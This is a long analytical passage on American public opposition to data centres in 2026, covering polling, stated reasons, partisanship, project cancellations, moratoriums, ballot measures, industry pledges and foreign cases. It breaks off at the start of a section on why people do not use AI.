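Milltown's figure is the hardest to explain. Like Heatmap, the firm asked registered voters in May about a data centre near their home, but it found half as much opposition. Milltown Partners is a communications firm that advises AI companies, and in *Behind the backlash* it promises to show clients which messages are most likely to move opinion. Its poll may still be right, but the figure is so far from the others that it shouldn't carry much weight alone.

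### Sponsors and shallow opinions

Other sponsors also have an interest in the answers, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for rules on AI. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) asked 2,202 voters to choose between a moratorium and "clear rules" that included protection against higher bills, and 57% chose the rules. When Milltown asked about a moratorium without offering an alternative, 49% supported it and 16% opposed it. Together, these results suggest that many people like a pause but would accept regulation instead.

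Poll results don't always match the sponsor's interests, however. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wants America to build more data centres. Yet its *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), a poll of 2,007 adults by Public First, found that 46% opposed a data centre in their community and 26% favoured one, the worst result among ten kinds of development. For power plants, 35% were in favour and 33% opposed.

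Many of these opinions were not well formed, at least in early 2026. In POLITICO's January poll, about a quarter of respondents either didn't know what a data centre was or misdescribed it, and some thought it was a place where the public can play virtual-reality games. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, surveyed 2,187 people for Caltech in March. 45% were unsure about a national ban on data centres, 35% supported it and 20% opposed it. About 10% supported both some kind of ban and a data centre in their own county, which the ban would have prevented. Opinions may have changed quickly partly because they were not well formed.

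### Is it about bills, water and noise?

Andy Masley, a blogger who argues that critics often misjudge data centres' environmental effects, thinks people oppose data centres for the reasons they give. He concedes that this conclusion suits him and that he could be "getting this one pretty wrong". His best evidence is a Gallup survey in April that let opponents answer in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills, and 16% mentioned pollution. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 14% expressed general negative views of AI. Masley notes that 13% had specific concerns about AI and that the two groups may overlap, so between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI.

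Surveys on what people expect data centres to do also fit his argument. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) surveyed 8,512 adults in January and put these questions to the three-quarters who had heard of data centres.

| Data centres are, for … | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 6% | 53% | 18% | 22% |
| Home energy costs | 8% | 50% | 13% | 28% |
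| Quality of life nearby | 8% | 40% | 22% | 29% |
| Local jobs | 34% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Local tax revenue | 31% | 16% | 17% | 36% |

In a Heatmap newsletter reproduced by Snuffysmith's Blog (2026), the share of Americans who said data centres had helped push up electricity prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in spring 2026, while opposition to data centres rose from 42% to 70%. Electricity prices have risen for several reasons, and data centres are clearly one of them only in some regions, but public opinion depends on what people believe about the cause. Among people open to a local data centre in POLITICO's poll, 39% would still support it if it added $25 a month to their bills, and 48% would oppose it.

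Caltech's researchers also found in March that electricity was the biggest environmental concern for 45% of respondents, compared with 27% for water use, 12% for groundwater contamination and 5% for noise. This is good evidence of how people rank environmental worries, but it can't show whether those worries matter more to them than AI, because the question covered only the environment. Other polls put water first or level with electricity. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that opponents in a June survey of 3,200 adults most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" to explain their opposition.

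Harvard's survey suggests that bills are only part of the explanation. People who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them, but this link shrank by about half when the researchers also took account of beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life had the strongest link to support, nearly three times as strong as any other. But believing that a data centre would make local life worse is close to not wanting one, so that link is unsurprising and is weak evidence of what causes opposition.

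On social media, people can give opinions that aren't on a pollster's list of answers. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to classify 798 Reddit posts about data centres. Opposing posts outnumbered supportive ones by 2.6 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments, though 57% of all posts took no side. They sorted the opposing posts into four themes: use of scarce resources (42.8%), disputed and secretive approvals (34.2%), political calls for a pause (about 13%) and corporate accountability (about 8%).

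The first of those shares is probably too high, because the method tends to find resource complaints. The researchers told the model to label as opposed any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, money or health, then grouped the model's explanations of its labels instead of the posts themselves. The data also end in January 2026, before most of the rise in opposition. The theme of secrecy is more interesting, because most surveys don't offer it as an answer. ARI's poll did ask whether large technology companies have too much power over communities when negotiating data centres, and 80% agreed, though people tend to agree with statements worded that way.

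Masley doubts that dislike of technology companies is the cause. He cites polls in which only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, and notes that Amazon's warehouses are among the more popular things to build. But people can like a company's products and still resent how it wins planning permission, so his evidence doesn't rule out anger about secrecy.

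### Or do data centres stand in for AI?

The rival explanation is that people are angry about AI itself, and data centres give them something local to oppose. Miquel Vila, who tracks local opposition for a project called Data Center Watch, told Fortune that many opponents see stopping data centres as a way to stop AI. The evidence quoted most often for this explanation is Milltown's finding that 8% of opponents know of a data centre near their home.

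That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports from the same survey that 8% of all Americans know of a data centre near their home, so opponents are as likely as anyone else to know of one. It also cites Pew's estimate that about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data centre, so many people live near one without knowing it. The poll asked about a data centre that a company might build, so distance from existing ones has little to do with why people oppose it.

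Better evidence comes from polls that vary what the data centre is for. In the ITIF poll, 42% supported building more data centres in America for online banking, streaming and photo storage, and 24% opposed it. For data centres used to train AI models, 31% were in favour and 33% against. Support fell from 54% to 46% among Republicans and from 41% to 29% among Democrats. Change Research tested a smaller change in wording. Nationally, opposition was 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't, but there was almost no difference for a data centre in the voter's own area. AI therefore seems to affect people's views of data centres more nationally than locally. Many voters may also now assume that any new data centre is for AI, in which case leaving out the word would change little.

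Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), which presents more results from the ITIF study, reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres. They are also more negative about other kinds of development, but the difference is much wider for data centres. When respondents to the same survey had to choose between concerns, resources and costs ranked highest. The study therefore supports both attitudes to AI and concerns about resources and costs as explanations for the opposition.

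University of Virginia researchers ran a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but judge a data centre by what they think of the AI industry. The institute argues that national security depends on data centres, so it has some reason to see opposition as a wider political problem. Its June survey partly counters that view. Among people who didn't already support a local data centre, half would do so for a one-off tax rebate of $10,000 or less, while 22% wanted more than $1 million. If they answered this hypothetical question honestly, those who named a price can't be objecting to AI very firmly.

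*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that local harm can't be the real objection because data centres now poll worse than coal plants, which raise the death rate around them. It also says that people mostly keep their opinion when told about the benefits. Clark and Halsey's December survey seems to support the second claim, because adding context to the water and electricity figures barely changed the answers. But that context was hardly reassuring, since it compared the water with 17 Olympic swimming pools or the monthly use of seven golf courses, and the electricity with the use of 100,000 homes or an aluminium smelter.

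The main problem with the AI explanation is that opposition to data centres and dislike of AI did not rise together. Between Annenberg's spring and summer 2026 surveys, opposition to local data centres rose 12 points, while the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Something else must have produced the rise in opposition. Masley suggests it was years of news stories about water and power, some of them misleading, followed by a wave of building that brought the subject to many more towns.

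An existing dislike of AI could still have contributed. Someone who disapproved of AI in 2024 may only have learned in 2026 that the data center proposed down the road would run it, and so come to think worse of the data center without changing their opinion of AI. Pollsters could test this by checking whether the two opinions have become more closely linked over time. Until they do, it seems reasonable to treat local costs as the main stated reason for opposition and dislike of AI as an additional reason for a minority.

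### What familiarity does

The evidence is poor for the technology industry's common assumption that people will accept data centres once they know more about them. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact* (2026) found that 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centres thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. CBS News and YouGov appear to have found the reverse in June. Miller (2026), in *CBS poll*, quotes their conclusion that the less people feel they know about data centres, the less likely they are to favour one.

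The two findings are consistent if people who know little mostly answer "not sure", which would make them less likely both to favour a data centre and to call it harmful. Learning more would turn some of them into supporters and more of them into critics. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so it's also possible that people who already disliked data centres read more about them.

People who live near a data centre may view them differently. In POLITICO's January poll, 53% of people within a mile of a data centre would support another, compared with 31% of those 20 miles or more away. Pew, however, found that living near one made little difference. Most existing data centres are in cities, where people are more used to large buildings, so the POLITICO result may reflect living in a city rather than experience of living near a data centre.

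### Party, age and place

Democrats oppose data centres more than Republicans do, by roughly 15 to 20 points in most polls.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters opposed | Republicans or Trump voters opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research, April | 73–76% | 53–55% |
| Heatmap, May | 78% | 63% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 69% | 54% |
| POLITICO, July | 53% | 33% |

The Heatmap figures come from Futurism, and the POLITICO figures come from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. All of the four polls except POLITICO's support the common description of the opposition as bipartisan, because they found majorities in both parties opposed.

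The gap between the parties may be growing. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that opposition grew much faster among Democrats in the first half of 2026. President Trump's support for data centres is a likely cause. In January, half of respondents supported a plan to build more of them nationally. When the question described a push by Trump to develop AI models by building data centres, support among Harris voters fell from 49% to 28%. That question added both Trump and AI, so the poll can't separate their effects. However, mentioning AI had a much smaller effect in Change Research's test, which suggests that Trump's name caused most of the fall.

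Early on, 55% of Trump voters who called themselves "MAGA Republicans" supported a local data centre, compared with 38% of his other voters and 36% of Harris voters, according to Viral Trends Report's *Data centers are a growing political issue* (2026), which reproduces a POLITICO article. When discussing risks, Republican officials tend to talk about tax breaks and the grid, and Democratic officials about the environment, Spotlight PA (2026) reports. Voters seem to differ less by party, since opponents in both parties used the words "water" and "power" most often in the University of Virginia's survey.

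Young adults are the most opposed in the more recent polls. Annenberg found 70% against among people under 30 and 57% among those 65 and over, and in May Heatmap found 80% against among people aged 18 to 34. Gallup had found no meaningful difference by age in March. Opposition in Gallup's poll ranged from 63% in the West to 76% in the Midwest. Heatmap found rural voters almost ten points more likely than suburban and urban ones to support a moratorium, which may reflect where companies now plan to build.

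### Opinion of AI itself

Americans were wary of AI before data centres became controversial. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed at about half since. In Annenberg's summer poll, 39% expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years, 18% expected it to help, and 35% expected equal amounts of both. Overall, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 58% of Republicans.

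Opinion varies widely between countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, the median share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%, with a range from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos polls online, so its samples in poorer countries overrepresent people who live in cities and have more education. In the Pew survey, only about one adult in eight in Kenya had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half in Japan.

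There is less evidence comparing countries on data centres. Public First, which surveyed several countries in 2026, calls the scale of opposition "uniquely American" and attributes much of the difference to Democrats. It works with groups on several sides of the debate. The finding is plausible because no other region has as many data centres per person. But opposition in America was also low until 2025, so it may grow in other countries once companies build there on the same scale.

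### Which worries come first

Annenberg asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect in 13 areas and subtracted the negative answers from the positive ones. Only medical research had a positive score, at +41. The table shows the relevant results alongside an August 2024 Pew survey, which gives the share who were extremely or very concerned, and an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, which gives the share who were concerned at all.

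| Worry about AI | Annenberg, net effect | Pew, highly concerned | Reuters/Ipsos, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | −63 | 71% | – |
| Misinformation | −39 (accuracy of news) | 66% (inaccurate information) | 77% (AI used to cause political chaos) |
| Jobs | −46 | 56% | 71% |
| Electricity use | – | – | 61% |

Privacy ranks first in both polls that include it. Jobs and misinformation swap places depending on how the question describes misinformation ("political chaos" is more alarming than "accuracy of news"). Energy ranks below both in the only poll here that covers all three, but it still worries a majority. These polls don't list water separately, and in polls on data centres it usually ranks level with electricity or just below it.

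Concern about losing control of AI is harder to rank against other concerns, because pollsters often ask about it in extreme terms. In a mid-2025 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race. That is lower than any figure for privacy, jobs or misinformation in the table, but high for a question about extinction.

Privacy is Americans' greatest concern about AI, but few cite it when they explain why they oppose data centres. This is another reason to doubt that opposition to data centres is mainly opposition to AI.

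## What has the opposition done to data-centre projects and laws?

Opponents of data centres have stopped dozens of American projects since the start of 2025, and they won almost every local vote on the subject in November 2026. New York and Texas have both held up permits for large sites, and state lawmakers propose tax breaks for the industry much less often than before. Construction has still kept growing, and developers had more capacity under way in the first half of 2026 than ever before. The opposition has therefore probably affected the terms on which companies build more than how much they build.

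### Where a project can be stopped

A developer needs agreement from several public bodies, and a refusal from any one of them can be enough to end a project.

| What the developer needs | Who decides | A recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Land zoned for the purpose | City, county or township | Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications (September 2026) |
| Water and sewer service | Local utility | Ypsilanti, Michigan, refused service to data centres for a year (April 2026) |
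| A grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Texas paused new connections (August 2026) |
| Air and water permits | State environmental agency | New York froze new permits for sites of 50 MW or more (July 2026) |
| Tax breaks | Legislature or local council | Maine barred data centres from state incentives (2026) |
| An electricity price and contract | State utility commission | Ohio made new data centres pay for most of the power they reserve (2025) |

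Most fights begin with zoning, the local rules on what can be built on a piece of land. Large sites are often on farmland, which a council has to rezone at a public hearing, so residents have a date to organise around.

A local refusal doesn't always stop a project. Fortune (2026) reports that Saline, a small community in Michigan, turned down a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. The developer had sued over the refusal, and the township settled. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that other developers are also fighting back, with some success.

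Opponents can use water service to challenge projects that local zoning can't stop. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory are planning a data centre near Ypsilanti, and state universities in Michigan generally don't have to follow local zoning. But the project still needs water, and the local utility's year-long halt covers any "delivery, commitment, reservation, extension, or approval" of service, according to Fortune (2026).

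### From approval to withdrawal in Virginia

The Prince William Digital Gateway was a plan by two developers, QTS and Compass, for dozens of data centres on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. Many of the landowners wanted to sell. The county board approved the rezoning by four votes to three in December 2023, after a 27-hour meeting. The vote came weeks before a new board took over, and the chair had already lost her party's primary to a critic of data centres.

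Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing. The developers appealed, but in spring 2026 Compass withdrew its part of the plan, about 800 acres, after "intense pushback from local residents", as quoted in The Spectator. S&P Global reports that QTS abandoned the project in early July.

The judge's ruling concerned newspaper notices, not water, power or the battlefield. The opponents delayed the project by two and a half years, during which neither developer could promise customers an opening date. A developer with customers waiting may well give up before the court case ends.

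In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, had needed the annexation to get city water. Beale redesigned the complex to avoid water cooling and continued with the project outside the city limits, and in December state regulators approved its power contract.

### Why the counts disagree

The two most quoted counts for the first quarter of 2026 differ by a factor of three. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the research service of the news site Heatmap, counted at least 20 cancelled projects worth $41 billion. Johnson (2026) describes another tracker, kept by the climate company Relae, in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. McLaren (2026) gives the value for that quarter in *Data center cancellations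 double*.

| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Jan.–March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | 2025 | 25 | – |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | Jan.–March 2026 | 20 or more | $41 billion |
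| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | July–Sept. 2026 | – | about $130 billion |
| Relae | Cancelled | July–Sept. 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

Most of the first-quarter gap comes from delays. If a council postpones its vote on a $2 billion project, Data Center Watch can add $2 billion to its total, while Heatmap adds nothing unless the developer abandons the project.

That doesn't explain the third quarter, when Heatmap and Relae were both counting cancellations and Heatmap's total was twice as large. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) says its figures come from a continuous survey of officials, regulatory filings and local media, and that they are larger than other estimates. It also seems to have revised them upwards. If the first-quarter figure of $41 billion still stood, the $260 billion total would leave about $89 billion for the second quarter, more than Data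 Center Watch found for cancellations and delays together. (Relae's total since 2024 is presumably $271 billion. Johnson's article has "million", which can't be right if one quarter came to $64 billion.)

Large numbers are good publicity for all three organisations, which each have something to sell. Heatmap Pro is a subscription service, Data Center Watch sells its full reports and belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, and Relae sells climate services. However, developers who paid for the data would presumably notice if it were bad.

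None of the counts proves that opposition caused a project to fail. Heatmap includes projects cancelled "after sustained local opposition", but a developer who faces protests may also have lost a tenant, a lender or a place in the queue for a grid connection, and could find it less embarrassing to blame the opposition. Heatmap reports that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were cancelled. To judge how much the backlash mattered, you would need the same figure for projects that nobody opposed, since developers drop many of those too.

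Counts of cancelled projects can also include the same planned capacity more than once. If a company wants one 500 MW site and proposes it in three counties, expecting to build in whichever agrees first, two of the proposals will be cancelled, perhaps after angry meetings, and the company will still have its 500 MW. Heatmap found two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, of which 21 came in the second half of the year. Part of the rise since 2024 must reflect the larger number of proposals, as Gizmodo (2026) points out.

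Other errors make the totals too low. Only about 60% of projects disclose how much the developer plans to invest, so Heatmap's dollar totals leave out many cancellations. No tracker can count a project that a company never proposed because a county looked hostile. Such cases are probably becoming more common, since *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes local and state governments that have adopted restrictions before any developer arrived.

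The number of organised opposition groups may be growing more slowly. Data Center Watch counted 833 at the end of March, double the number three months earlier, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the count was 843 by the end of June. Growth may have slowed because every state but Hawaii already had groups.

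### Moratoriums and their legal status

By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to adopt a moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building data centres (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Far more state politicians have proposed moratoriums than have enacted them.

| Place | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Governor's order of 14 July: no new environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more, for up to a year | In force |
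| New York | Responsible Data Center Development Act, including a one-year moratorium | Passed both houses in June; governor had not signed it by 2 December |
| Texas | Governor's order of 3 August: no new grid connections until developers answer an audit | Grid operator aimed to finish the audit in December |
| Texas | Governor's order of 21 September: no new environmental permits | Regulators were reviewing applications again by 18 November |
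| Maine | Statewide moratorium | Vetoed |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | Pause on new applications | Board voted for it in September |

New York was the first state to pause new hyperscale data centres (Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*). Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the environmental department from issuing discretionary permits, except where it has already judged an application complete (SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026)). The legislature had passed its own moratorium six weeks earlier, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. That bill would also add a new article to the state's environmental law and place further obligations on developers (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*).

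Hochul can withdraw her order at any time, but only the legislature could repeal the act, which is one reason its supporters want her to sign it. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) describes a rally for the bill on 2 December.

Texas is the more surprising case because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". He later changed course, as Cobler (2026) describes in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. In June 2026 Abbott told the grid operator and the state's utility regulator to make data centres pay in full for the infrastructure they need. In August he stopped new grid connections until an audit had established each project's owners, tax breaks, and use of power and water. In September he also paused environmental permits.

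The Texas pause on data-centre approvals has been less severe than it sounds. It could delay about 300 large projects but doesn't cover many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). The grid operator told regulators in August that it hoped to finish its audit of data centres by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Environmental regulators were processing applications again within about eight weeks of the September order, and two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

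Outside New York, proposals to ban or pause data centres have usually failed. By July, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered one. Six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed one, S&P Global reports, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. Governor Janet Mills of Maine issued the veto, objecting that the bill made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. She signed a separate law that bars data centres from state tax incentives.

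More attempts to pause new data centres are coming. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) listed New Hampshire, Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Oklahoma in September. Loudoun County, in northern Virginia, voted for a pause that month (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*), and Virginia lawmakers proposed moratoriums in October (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*, 2026). In Washington state, Governor Bob Ferguson backed stricter rules in December, while environmental justice groups kept pushing for a moratorium (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

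Bills that don't ban anything may matter more in the long run. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), Tim Bernard, who tracks legislation for the environmental justice group Halt the Harm Network, compares about 308 bills from the years up to summer 2025 with 473 from the 2026 sessions. The number offering new or larger incentives fell from about 98 (32%) to 54 (11%), and some of the newer incentives reward developers for reducing the harm they do. Most bills never become law, so these figures are better evidence of what politicians think voters want than of what developers face.

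### Elections

Georgia's Public Service Commission decides what the state's main utility may charge. In November 2025 Democrats won two of its five seats, after about three decades of Republican control. Opposition to data centres "helped tip elections" there and in Virginia, according to Fortune (2025).

That claim is plausible, but the Georgia result is better evidence of anger about bills than of opposition to data centres. Georgia Power's rates had risen several times in the previous few years, largely to pay for fuel and for two nuclear reactors that went far over budget. Voters angry about the increases had reason to vote out the commissioners whether they blamed data centres or the reactors. Democrats also did well in other states that night.

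Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the November 2026 midterms. Voters opposed data centres in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned them outright. A Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

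Other counts differ slightly but also show voters rejecting data centres. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts 13 states, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, counts nearly 40 towns. Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote, close to the share of people who tell pollsters they oppose a local data centre.

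These votes are stronger evidence than a poll because people knew the result could stop a real building, although some of the Illinois questions were only advisory. But the places that voted are unusual. A measure generally reaches the ballot where a council or a group of residents is already worried, so towns that would welcome a data centre rarely vote on one.

Statewide races are much harder to interpret. Several winners had campaigned on data centres:

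- Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.
- Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine, also elected governor, had called for a pause in construction.
- Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, had called his opponent "the face of data centers".
- James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which the campaign group Good Jobs First expects to cost about $3.3 billion.

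Democrats also gained a third seat on Georgia's utility commission, which gave them control of it. But all of these winners were Democrats in a midterm under a Republican president, and Ruddock herself cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. In Texas, Abbott had already paused data centres before the vote, so the two candidates' positions were fairly similar, and he still lost. Comparing how votes shifted in counties with and without a proposed data centre would be more informative.

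The industry's campaign spending seems to have achieved little. Leading the Future is a campaign fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its network spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, and an affiliate spent heavily in Ohio, where Brown won. The candidates it supported might have lost by more without the advertising, so these results don't show that it backfired.

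### The federal pledge and the companies' promises

The federal government has little power over local zoning, and the Trump administration wants data centres built quickly. In March 2025 its concern was probably permits, but by 2026 it also had to deal with anger about electricity bills. On 4 March 2026 seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy the new power supply their data centres need, and to pay for the grid upgrades and for the capacity that utilities set aside for them, whether or not they use it.

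The pledge covers new power supply as well as power lines, so it could also hold down wholesale prices if the new power stations open when the data centres do. But it has no legal force and doesn't bind the many developers who didn't sign, and gas turbines are scarce.

In January 2026 Microsoft had promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, put back more water than it uses, and stop asking towns for property tax cuts. In February Anthropic said it would pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need, and would work with utilities to estimate and cover any price increases they cause for other customers. Its promise to cover price increases deals with the wholesale market, but it depends on estimates, and analysts of the mid-Atlantic grid disagree about how much of its price rise data centres caused.

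Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* doubted that the companies' response was effective enough to prevent a series of local bans. Local bans followed, and opposition in the polls kept rising through the summer. The companies' promises may still have persuaded some councils, but they are too recent for anyone to have checked whether the companies have kept them.

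### Tariffs for large users

A tariff is the set of prices and conditions that a regulator approves for a class of customers, and it is binding, unlike a pledge. Several states now use tariffs to require large customers to sign long contracts or pay minimum bills.

Ohio's regulator approved one of the first data-centre tariffs in July 2025, for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 MW but uses only 40 MW still pays for 85 MW. In Virginia, Dominion's largest customers will have to sign 14-year contracts from 2027 and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity and 60% of the generating capacity they have asked for.

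When the Ohio rule required prospective data centres to commit money, their requests to AEP Ohio immediately fell from about 30 GW to about 13 GW. Some developers may have gone to states with easier terms. Others were probably never likely to build, and if so, the same is true of many projects in the cancellation counts.

A tariff of this kind protects other customers from paying for idle equipment, but not from higher market prices.

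### Ireland, the Netherlands and Chile

Opposition has also grown in other countries, and Data Center Watch now tracks it in Europe, Australia and South Africa. Three countries had serious disputes over data centres before most Americans had heard of the issue, and the grounds for stopping a project differed in each.

Ireland restricted new data centres mainly because engineers worried about running out of electricity, although campaigners had objected to them for years. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. By then the grid operator had effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin, and it expected to continue until about 2028. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced that policy with rules requiring large new data centres to have generators or batteries on site or nearby that can match their demand, and to cover 80% of their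 yearly use with new Irish renewable power.

The Dutch case looks more like the American ones. The council of Zeewolde, a town of about 23,000 people, approved a huge Meta data centre in December 2021. In March 2022 a local party that opposed it came first in the council election, and Meta gave up the project that year. The national government then banned the largest data centres almost everywhere, with exceptions for two areas in the north. The country still has many smaller data centres.

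In Chile, Google had permission for a data centre in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago, that could have drawn 169 litres of groundwater a second. Residents campaigned against it during a long drought, and in February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told Google to take account of climate change. Later that year, Google said it would start again with air cooling, much as it had done in Uruguay.

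Opponents forced a redesign in Chile and a withdrawal in the Netherlands, while Irish officials restricted data centres largely on their own initiative. The American opposition is unusual in its speed and in the number of separate local authorities it can appeal to. A developer turned away in one American county can apply in the next, but applying elsewhere helps little in a country with a single grid operator.

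### Does opposition limit the supply of AI?

The opposition has not yet visibly slowed data-centre growth. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports the property firm CBRE's finding that supply in the main North American markets reached 10,903 MW in the first half of 2026, up 33.7% from a year earlier. A record 7,481 MW was under construction, of which customers had already leased 80.4%. Only 1.4% of existing space was vacant.

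Such low vacancy means that companies want more data centres than they can get. The International Energy Agency attributes the near-term shortfall to a lack of chips, turbines and grid connections. Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, estimated in February that 30–50% of the 16 GW that developers planned to finish in 2026, or roughly 5 to 8 GW, would be late because of power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment (Hiar, 2026, in *Data center construction delays grow*). Sightline's database then contained only nine cancelled projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

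The projects that Heatmap counted as cancelled in 2025 totalled 4.7 GW, and most would not have opened for years. Their combined capacity is less than 5% of the 106 GW that BloombergNEF expects American data centres to need by 2035.

The 2026 losses are much larger, but the usual comparison exaggerates them. Heatmap compares its count of $260 billion in cancelled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend this year (earlier estimates were about $725 billion), which suggests that opponents have cost the industry a third of its budget. But the $800 billion is one year of worldwide spending, much of it on chips, while the $260 billion is what a wider group of developers had hoped to spend over several years on sites that mostly had no permits. If a company cancels a site in Ohio and sends the chips to one in Louisiana, its spending for the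 year doesn't change.

The effect of opposition on supply could grow. Heatmap estimates that projects worth roughly $1 trillion now face sustained or meaningful opposition. A large site usually takes several years to go from proposal to opening, so the cancellations of 2026 would reduce supply towards the end of the decade. By then manufacturers may have caught up with orders for turbines and transformers, which would make local consent a larger part of what limits construction.

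Opposition and the shortage of grid connections also make each other worse. Sites with enough power nearby are scarce, and a developer who loses a site in a zoning vote may have to join the back of another utility's queue for a connection. A developer who builds a gas plant on site instead needs an air permit, which gives opponents another chance to object.

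## What reasons do people give for not using AI?

Most people who don't use generative AI say they don't need it or aren't interested in it. Far fewer cite electricity and water use, the main complaints in the fights over data centres. In a 2025 poll that offered American non-users eight answers, 53% chose "I don't need it" and 12% chose the environment. Privacy usually falls in between, but the share who cite it ranges from 5% to 79% depending on whom researchers ask and how. The reasons people give may not be what caused their choice.

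### What the pollsters asked

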